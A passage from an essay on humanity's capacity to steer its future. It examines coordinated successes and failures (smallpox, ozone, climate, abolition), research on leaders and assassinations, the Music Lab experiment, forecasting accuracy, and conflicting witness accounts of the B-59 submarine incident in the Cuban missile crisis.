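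The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for that. He asked missionaries with radios to report where the cases were, and vaccinated the people around them. This became the campaign's main method, usually called surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination:

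1. Health workers looked for cases by asking in schools and markets, and later by going from house to house and offering rewards for reports.
2. They isolated each patient.
3. They vaccinated everyone the patient had been in contact with, and then the people around those contacts. Symptoms took about 12 days to appear and the vaccine often worked even a few days after exposure, so a quick team could get ahead of the virus.
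4. They watched the area for new cases and started again if they found one.

Rough arithmetic shows why this took so much less vaccine. Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. The disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one, so vaccination has to prevent more than four in five infections. In a district of a million people, mass vaccination would have to protect over 800,000. But if the district has 20 patients, and nearly everyone they might infect is among the 200 people around each one, 4,000 vaccinations could be enough. The method depends on finding almost every case, so the searches mattered as much as the vaccine.

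The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of that.

The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, while the United States contributed money and staff, and an American, D. A. Henderson, ran the programme. This cooperation is impressive for two governments that were aiming nuclear missiles at each other, but their interests conflicted much less than those of the ten boats in the fishery example. Both countries had to keep vaccinating their own people as long as smallpox survived anywhere, so each gained from the other's contribution.

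They cooperated less well when their interests did conflict. During the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. It had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet programme grew afterwards.

The campaign also benefited from the biology of the virus. Only humans carried smallpox, patients rarely spread it before they were visibly ill, and the vaccine left a scar, so health workers could see who had been vaccinated. Polio is much harder to find because most infected people have no symptoms. WHO and its partners set out in 1988 to eradicate it by 2000 and missed that date. An earlier WHO campaign against malaria began in 1955 and gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides in many places and donors had lost interest. The malaria and polio campaigns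 don't seem to have lacked determination, so smallpox is good evidence that governments can coordinate to remove a danger, but mainly one that is relatively easy to detect and contain.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once widely used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required a full phase-out.

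Every country has since ratified the treaty, but far fewer had to agree at the beginning. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter. To win over the rest of the world, the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years, and from 1990 paid for their switch to other chemicals. Governments still pay for this, and in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million unspent from earlier rounds, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

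Rich countries also had a strong reason to act whatever others did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate from the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and give it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. This made the problem much easier for the United States than overfishing is for a fishing crew, which loses money if it alone stays in port.

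Substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs low. DuPont had looked for replacements in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation looked likely, and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. Companies had good reason to believe that they could develop substitutes, but the treaty gave them a market, so the existence of substitutes doesn't fully explain the treaty's success.

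The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Chlorine in the atmosphere had fallen 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone layer is slowly healing* (2023). Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the chemicals already released take decades to break down. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 assessment's estimates that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

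The ozone hole can still be large in a single year. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusual weather strengthened the ring of cold wind around Antarctica. It averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak weeks. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole, cites an estimate that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. The treaty therefore made a noticeable but modest difference that year. This comparison probably understates the treaty's effect, since without it the chemicals would presumably have kept increasing after 2000.

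Scientists can check much of this by measuring the air, without relying on what governments report. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities took action. The treaty's members are now trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more of another gas, HFC-23, than their reports account for.

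### Carbon dioxide

Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly two-thirds higher than in 1992. They grew by 0.9 per cent a year over the past decade and reached a record in 2025, according to the annual Global Carbon Budget, cited in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026).

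The same researchers expect fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Their margin of error runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, and their lead author, Pierre Friedlingstein, attributes about half of the decline to the war in Iran and the wider crisis in the Middle East, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). Fossil emissions also dipped in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998, 2009 and 2020. The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026) notes that each dip followed an economic disruption and that emissions then rose again. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026.

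In Paris, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. The United Nations said in September 2026 that warming would exceed that limit within years. To bring it back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or almost 6 per cent a year. If they carried out everything they have planned, they would cut emissions by at most 15 per cent, according to UN figures in the German report *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). This is a fairly direct test of whether humanity controls its future, because governments set a shared goal and are not meeting it.

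The treaties may still have done some good, since nobody knows what emissions would have been without them. According to We Demain, 40 countries significantly cut their fossil emissions while their economies grew between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric cars now offset about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Governments helped make solar panels cheap by subsidising them for decades, partly to protect the climate.

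Four features seem to account for much of the difference between the successes and the failures:

| | Smallpox | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear target** | No cases anywhere | No production for most uses | A temperature limit, with no binding share for each country |
| **Few producers** | About 30 countries with regular outbreaks in 1967 | A small number of companies | Billions of users and many powerful industries |
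| **Cheap substitute** | Vaccination cost far less than the disease | Within a few years, for most uses | Now for much electricity, less so for steel and flying |
| **Checkable compliance** | House searches and vaccination scars | Measurements of the air | Fuel records and satellites, but weak penalties |

The availability of substitutes probably matters most. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since greatly raised their estimates of climate damage, so the benefit figure is out of date, but it helps explain why the United States never ratified the treaty. Verifying emissions was a smaller obstacle, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions quite well from the fuel it burns. However, the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty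 for missing it.

Features that fit so few cases are easy to find, and the table could mislead readers who treat it as a list of requirements. The effort to end British slavery had hardly any of these advantages.

### The abolition of British slavery

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. They collected testimony from sailors, published a diagram of a packed slave ship, and organised petitions, which about 390,000 people signed in 1792. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833, after another campaign, it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The government paid £20 million in compensation, around 40 per cent of its yearly spending, all of it to slave owners.

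The philosopher William MacAskill uses this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that moral change can depend on particular people and campaigns. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and he thinks that a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who points out in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain felt uneasy about slavery long before the 1780s and did almost nothing about it. So disapproval alone can't explain why a movement appeared when it did.

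Brown attributes the rise of the British movement against the slave trade to the American Revolution. During the war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty and slavery, and opposing the slave trade became a way for British people to show that their country and their causes were morally serious. The war also took the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas out of the empire, where they could have helped Caribbean sugar planters defend the trade. Brown suggests that if Britain had kept its American colonies, an effective movement might have come much later or not at all.

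Other historians give economics or social structure a larger role. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and that British industrialists had come to see the planters' protected market as a burden. In his view the campaigners were sincere, but Parliament listened to them because slavery had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, so abolition damaged a valuable business. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the effort against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. If Drescher is even roughly right, Williams's theory does not easily explain the 1807 ban, though it may better explain the 1833 act abolishing slavery,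 passed when the sugar colonies were weaker.

Enslaved people also helped force an end to slavery. They won their freedom by war in Haiti, which became independent in 1804. Tens of thousands rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and many British politicians concluded that slavery would end in bloodshed if Parliament didn't end it first.

Abolition also had support outside Britain. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to leave the slave trade. This suggests that somebody would have attacked slavery without the London committee, but it doesn't show that they would have won everywhere. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon brought it back in 1802.

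The evidence seems to favour MacAskill on the timing, and probably on Britain's willingness to pay so much. It is weaker on whether slavery would still be legal today, because that depends on two centuries of history that never happened. Brown's version also gives a good deal of credit to a war that nobody fought to free slaves. The campaigners wanted abolition and worked for it, so abolition, like the American Constitution, is a result that people intended but might easily have failed to achieve. But the more their success depended on that war, the less it shows that determined people can generally get such results.

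Abolition had only one of the four features, a clear target. Many people profited from slavery, planters had no equally cheap source of labour, and ships could hide from the navy or sail under another flag. After 1807, slave traders still carried about three million Africans across the Atlantic, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. Britain could enforce its policy through naval patrols, payments to foreign governments and sometimes attacks on their ports because it was the strongest naval power in the world. Abolition shows that a people can give up a profitable practice at great cost, but it is weaker evidence that rivals of equal strength could agree to do so.

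### Why deliberate action has side effects

Agreement would still leave the other half of the missing premise, which is knowledge of the consequences. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why actions with a clear purpose so often produce results that nobody expected. He was careful to say that such results aren't always bad. He named five sources:

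1. Ignorance. People act without relevant knowledge, sometimes because nobody has it and sometimes because it would take too long to find out. When engineers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, no one knew what happened to them in the stratosphere.
2. Error. People misjudge a situation, often by assuming that what was true before will stay true. The Montreal Protocol exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5 per cent to leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found otherwise. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6 per cent leaks, which could delay recovery outside the polar regions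 by about seven years.
3. The "imperious immediacy of interest". People want the intended result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. Companies replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which leave ozone alone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Scientists knew fairly early that HFCs trapped heat, but saving the ozone layer was more urgent.
4. Basic values. People do what their values require without asking about the results, and the results may then undermine those values. Merton's example, from Max Weber, is the Puritans, who worked hard and lived simply out of religious duty, became rich, and found that wealth weakened their piety.
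5. Self-defeating predictions. A public forecast changes what people do, and so makes itself false. Merton thought this had happened to Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers formed unions partly in response, and the unions slowed the process down.

More research might have helped with the first two. It would do little about the third, because the people involved may already have the facts and set them aside, or about the fourth, because people believe it would be wrong to act otherwise, whatever the facts are.

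Self-defeating predictions can also help people gain control. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists predicted severe damage to the ozone layer, governments restricted CFCs, and the worst of the damage never came. Ord presumably hopes his own warnings will prove wrong in the same way.

Side effects do less harm when people can notice and correct them. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed at Kigali to reduce HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the reduction will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) dates the peak in global HFC production and consumption to 2023. The correction came almost thirty years after the original treaty, which was soon enough in this case because HFCs did their damage gradually.

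### From solving problems to choosing a direction

Each of the campaigns against smallpox, ozone-depleting chemicals and slavery had one thing to eliminate, so its members could work together while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Soviet and American doctors could vaccinate people in Somalia without agreeing on what the country should become. Campaigners could also tell when they had finished. Nobody could confirm in the same way that a civilisation was heading in the right direction, and people who want different futures might not agree on what counts as progress.

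In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that humans are good at steering on a small or medium scale, as in building projects and mass vaccination, but seldom try on the largest scale, for example by deciding what international politics should look like in fifty years. Their list of serious efforts to shape the world includes abolition, the founding of the United Nations and the rise of communism. They argue that neither the number of supporters nor the competence of the organisers explains very well which efforts succeeded, and that all of them had important unexpected consequences.

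Communism is the closest of these to an attempt to choose a whole civilisation's direction. Its leaders had a theory of history, and by the middle of the twentieth century they ruled about a third of the world's people. They put production under a common plan, as Engels had wanted. China's plan for rapid industrial growth, which began in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions, partly because local officials reported harvests that didn't exist and few people dared to correct them. This failure doesn't prove that every such attempt must fail, and a society with a free press might have noticed the hunger sooner. But the leaders had the power to carry out their plan, and the result was still very different from what they had promised.

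Ord could answer that survival doesn't require anyone to choose a direction for civilisation. It may be enough to treat each great danger as a separate problem, with its own target and inspectors, as governments did with CFCs. This seems the most promising way to use the successes, but those campaigns had time to recover from bad starts. The smallpox programme made slow progress for seven years before its members funded it adequately, and the ozone hole had already opened when governments signed the protocol. If a danger could end civilisation the first time it struck, governments would have to act before they had comparable evidence of damage.

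## Measuring the part played by chance and by individuals

History happens only once. Historians who disagree about what ended British slavery can't rerun the nineteenth century without the London committee, and no one can find out how a country that grew rich under one ruler would have done under a rival.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge how much chance mattered. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and told some groups none. Students who were given an ending tended to rate it as more likely than students who weren't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as though they didn't know how the war ended. The feeling that farming or the First World War was bound to happen is therefore weak evidence that it was. Stories about narrow escapes aren't much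 better as evidence that chance decided the outcome, since anyone can think of a small change that might have altered it, and usually nobody can check.

A few researchers have found partial ways around the problem. Some look for moments when chance changed one thing in a country and nothing else. Others build small artificial worlds that they can run more than once.

### Leaders who died in office

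Thomas Carlyle thought that a few great individuals made history. Leo Tolstoy disagreed, arguing that so-called great men were little more than labels for events they could not influence, and he believed that no method could settle the question. *Do Leaders Matter?*, by the economists Jones and Olken (2005), proposed a method that settles part of it.

Economic growth affects who is in power, so comparing growth under different leaders doesn't show how much the leaders themselves matter. Booms help presidents win re-election, for example, and seem to make coups less likely. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, and had usable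 growth figures for 57 of the other 77. Those 57 included Mao Zedong and Harold Holt, an Australian prime minister who drowned while diving.

The test works like this:

1. Calculate the country's average growth in the five years before the death and the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.
2. Take the difference between the two averages.
3. Compare its size with the changes that normally happen in that country from one five-year period to the next.
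4. If leaders make no difference, the changes around their deaths should be no bigger than usual.

The direction of the change doesn't matter, because a country can lose a good leader or a bad one. The average change was almost exactly zero.

Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 percentage points. Five-year averages are steadier, so the difference between two of them should have a standard deviation of about 6 × √(2/5) ≈ 3.8 points. Around leaders' deaths, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, was 31 per cent larger than expected. That raises the 3.8 to about 4.3. If a new leader is no more like the old one than a stranger would be, the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth is

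√(0.312 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year.

A country that grows at 3.5 per cent a year for a decade ends up about 16 per cent richer than one that grows at 2 per cent, so the effect is large. The evidence is moderately strong. If leaders made no difference, a result at least this extreme would turn up about 6 per cent of the time on one of Jones and Olken's two statistical tests and 2 per cent of the time on the other. As a check, they repeated the comparison with dates five years too early and found nothing unusual.

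The effect seemed to come from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats it was about 2.1 points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders made no detectable difference. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders matter where institutions are too weak to restrain them.

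The method would miss some influential leaders. If a ruling party always replaces a dead leader with someone who has the same policies, growth won't change, however much those policies matter. Five-year comparisons also can't show whether a leader's influence lasts for a century. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they could easily have missed an effect.

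Even where leaders clearly affected growth, they may not have got what they wanted. Machel nationalised private land, most Portuguese settlers left, and a guerrilla war began. He presumably didn't want the economy to collapse, so if his policies caused the collapse, he influenced the economy without having much control over it.

### Different growth figures, different answers

The contrast between autocracies and democracies has not held up well. Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009), in *Is Newer Better?*, repeated the analysis with the next version of the Penn World Table, the international data set that Jones and Olken had used. Equatorial Guinea had the slowest growth of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one, although the two versions were supposed to differ only slightly.

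With the newer figures, growth still changed by more than usual after leaders died, but the result was no longer statistically significant when Johnson and colleagues left out an extra year or two after the death. Autocrats' deaths no longer had a significant effect, while those of democratic leaders did, which is the opposite of the original finding. Johnson and colleagues don't treat the newer version as correct, because revisions to the table aren't always improvements. The results of most of the 13 growth studies they checked changed little. The leadership study was more sensitive to revisions because it used yearly figures, which differ far more between versions than long-run averages do.

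Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, estimated national leaders' contributions to economic growth using a method that researchers use to evaluate teachers. A teacher whose class does well one year may be very good, or may just have had able pupils, so the method moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the results are noisy. For national leaders, on average, only an eighth to a quarter of any extra growth during their time in office counts towards the estimate of their contribution. If a country's growth is 4 percentage points higher than expected from its circumstances, the best guess is that its leader added between half a point and one point.

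Easterly and Pennings still estimated that the standard deviation of leaders' effects was around 1 to 1.5 points, close to Jones and Olken's figure. Like Johnson and colleagues, they couldn't confirm that autocrats matter more. In a later paper, *Leader Value Added*, they found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. So it is fairly likely that leaders as a group matter, but it is very hard to tell which ones helped. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a country's future by choosing good leaders, because even a whole term's growth record is a poor guide to whether the choice was right.

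### Assassins who missed

In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall where Adolf Hitler had given a speech. It killed eight people, but Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) used attempts like this one to make another sort of comparison, in a study of political institutions and war.

Jones and Olken compared countries where an attempt to assassinate the leader succeeded with countries where one failed. They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. The attempts themselves aren't random, because people are more likely to try to kill a leader in a country that is already in trouble. But once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies may depend on a few centimetres or a few minutes.

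In *Do Assassinations Change History?* (NBER, 2008), Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an attack on its autocrat if the autocrat died than if the autocrat survived. On average, this change lasted. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. They also found that assassinations affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

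The comparison is better than most in history, but imperfect. A crumbling government may be both worse at protecting its leader and more likely to fall, which would make the effect of assassination look larger than it is. Part of the 13-point gap could also come from the failed attempts, if autocrats who survive respond by tightening control. Only some of the 59 leaders killed were autocrats, so the estimate depends on a small number of cases.

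If the result is roughly right, small accidents that determine whether an assassination succeeds, such as a gust of wind or an early departure, can change how a country is governed. That is strong evidence of contingency, but it doesn't show that assassins control what happens next. In 1881 Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II, hoping to bring down the autocracy. That same morning, he had approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on new laws. His son dropped the plan and strengthened the police. The assassins may well have changed Russian history, but in almost the opposite direction from the one they wanted.

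### The same songs in eight worlds

In 2006, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, which described a way to run a very small piece of history several times. For the study, often called the Music Lab experiment, they set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Over two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, listened to songs, rated them, and could download the ones they liked.

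The website randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads showed how appealing each song was to people choosing alone. The others could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. They were randomly split among eight separate "worlds", each of which began with every count at zero and showed only its own downloads. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second they appeared in a list with the most popular at the top.

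Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads between worlds, then averaging the gaps over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. For comparison, they randomly split the people who had chosen alone into two groups and measured the gap between the groups. The gaps were larger when people could see what others had chosen, and larger still when the website ranked the songs.

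The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came 26th among people choosing alone, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five.

Anyone who had seen only the world where "Lockdown" won could have plausibly explained its success by its tune or lyrics, but people who saw it come 40th in another world could have used the same tune and lyrics to explain its failure.

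In both experiments, the gap between hits and flops was wider in all eight worlds than when people chose alone. The overall pattern was therefore predictable, even though the winners weren't. This fits Dafoe's point that regular patterns are easier to see over centuries. If history ran again from the end of the last ice age, perhaps farming would spread every time, but with different crops, languages and religions.

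That is only a guess, and the experiment gives it limited support. A visitor who downloaded a mediocre song lost nothing, whereas a village that copies its neighbours' mediocre crops may go hungry. Where people suffer from their bad choices, popularity is probably less likely to keep an inferior option in use. The experiment seems a better guide to matters in which people mainly want to do what others do, such as which currency to accept or which side of the road to drive on. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets than on their website, because real markets also have advertising and critics.

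*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up in which researchers reversed the popularity rankings, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real for most songs, although the very best ones eventually recovered. The researchers had at least some control over the group's choices because they set the rankings that listeners saw. The group did not have this control itself, since the listeners didn't know the rankings had been reversed.

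### How far ahead experts can see

Even a very influential leader needs some idea of what different policies will lead to. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics, then waited to see what happened. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As the Long Now Foundation summarises them, pundits did no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" and often did worse than ordinary people who followed the news. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, but simple rules that extended past trends did better than both groups.

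Tetlock later found much better forecasters in a tournament that an American intelligence agency began in 2011. Some volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently accurate, and training improved people's results. But most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

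Evidence about longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found few. Few of the forecasts gave probabilities, and many were too vague to score. One from 1977 said that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon. By the mid-1980s that was about right for new cars but far too high for all cars on the road, which averaged about 17. Other forecasts did well. In 1980 forecasters expected the world's population to reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 3 per cent too high. But population is one of the easier things to predict, because most of the people who will become parents in the next two decades have already been born.

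Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The team analysed the answers in 2022 and 2023, when the longest forecasts had come due. They chose these subjects because weapons programmes and borders change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance.

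Forecasters can easily seem accurate about rare events. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If 3 of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gave every country a 3 per cent chance scores 0.029, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between countries. A forecaster who gave 50 per cent to six countries, including the right three, and zero to the rest scores 0.015. Comparing specialists with generalists helps show whether knowledge of a subject improves forecasts.

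Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-term forecasts. The difference is probably because building a bomb takes years of work and equipment that only some countries have, so there are few candidates, while borders can change suddenly. Within five years of the 1988 forecasts, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had broken up into more than twenty countries.

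Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So even their best result depends partly on luck, because they could score the forecasts against only one history.

Newer evidence covers shorter periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely an AI system was to achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters typically gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 9 per cent chance should happen about one time in eleven. AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments too, but a contest that ends within a year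 can't show how well people or AI systems forecast events 25 years ahead.

### Steering without a forecast

Predicting what will happen is also different from knowing what a policy would do. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without controlling it, but a government that wants to prevent a war needs to know what would follow from a threat, a concession or doing nothing. Forecasting tournaments mostly test whether people can predict what will happen. It is harder to test whether they know what each policy would do, because only one policy gets tried, and historians have the same problem.

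Chance therefore makes control harder, because it moves events in directions nobody chose and makes the results of a choice harder to foresee. For example, someone making a twenty-year plan for Russia in 1880 would have needed to know whether a bomb would kill the tsar the next year.

People might still keep control by correcting their course, as Deutsch suggests. Suppose that each decade a random shock that nobody can predict pushes a society away from where its members want to be, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If nobody responds, the shocks add up, and after 100 decades the society's distance from its goal has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 units. If people undo half of the remaining distance every decade before the next shock arrives, the standard deviation settles at about 1.2 units, however long the process lasts.

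The second society has large advantages. Its members agree on the goal, can see how far they are from it, and have the power to move back. It also never suffers a shock that destroys it.

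## Nuclear near misses as a test of control

A society can correct its mistakes only if it survives them, and it might not survive a nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Almost everyone wanted these weapons to stay unused, so this record meets the first condition for control, that outcomes match what people would choose. But if the weapons stayed unused only because a few incidents happened to end well, people got the outcome they wanted without controlling it.

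### Submarine B-59

Ord begins *The Precipice* with an incident on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had been installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States had blockaded the island. An American warship detected a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small depth charges to force it to surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, so its crew didn't know whether a war had started. Its ventilation had broken down, the temperature on board was 45 to 60°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide.

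In Ord's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But Vasili Arkhipov, whom Ord describes as the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard B-59, so Savitsky needed his consent too. Arkhipov refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface. Ord accepts that Savitsky might not have followed through on his order, but thinks a nuclear strike on the American ships would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

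### What the witnesses disagree about

Much of this version goes back to Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on B-59. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says that Savitsky became furious after about four hours of explosions and told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. After consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Savitsky decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a firing key, or say that the political officer agreed to a launch.

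The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University, published evidence that the most dangerous moment came later, after the submarine had surfaced to charge its batteries. Its main new document is a 1997 talk in which Arkhipov described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells fired near the submarine. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said in 2012 that Savitsky had taken this for an attack.

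| | Where the danger arose | What Savitsky did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orlov** | Underwater | Ordered the torpedo made ready | He calmed down and consulted two officers |
| **Ketov** | On the surface | Called for an emergency dive and the torpedo | A man with signalling equipment blocked the stairs, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling |
| **Arkhipov** | On the surface | Was too shocked to give orders, but might have dived and thought he was at war | It "became clear" that the planes were firing past the submarine |

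All three had limitations as witnesses. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he resented the publicity as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. The commanders also left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962.

It is also unclear whose consent Savitsky needed. The archive identifies Arkhipov as the brigade's chief of staff, not its commander. According to The National Interest's *Exposed*, two officers could normally approve a launch, but Arkhipov had a say because he was on board. The National Security Archive notes elsewhere that the captains received their instructions for using the torpedoes orally, so the exact rules are hard to reconstruct. The warhead also needed some preparation, so a launch could not have immediately followed an order to make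 it ready. It seems fairly likely that Savitsky panicked and called for the weapon, but less likely that Arkhipov cast a deciding vote against firing it.

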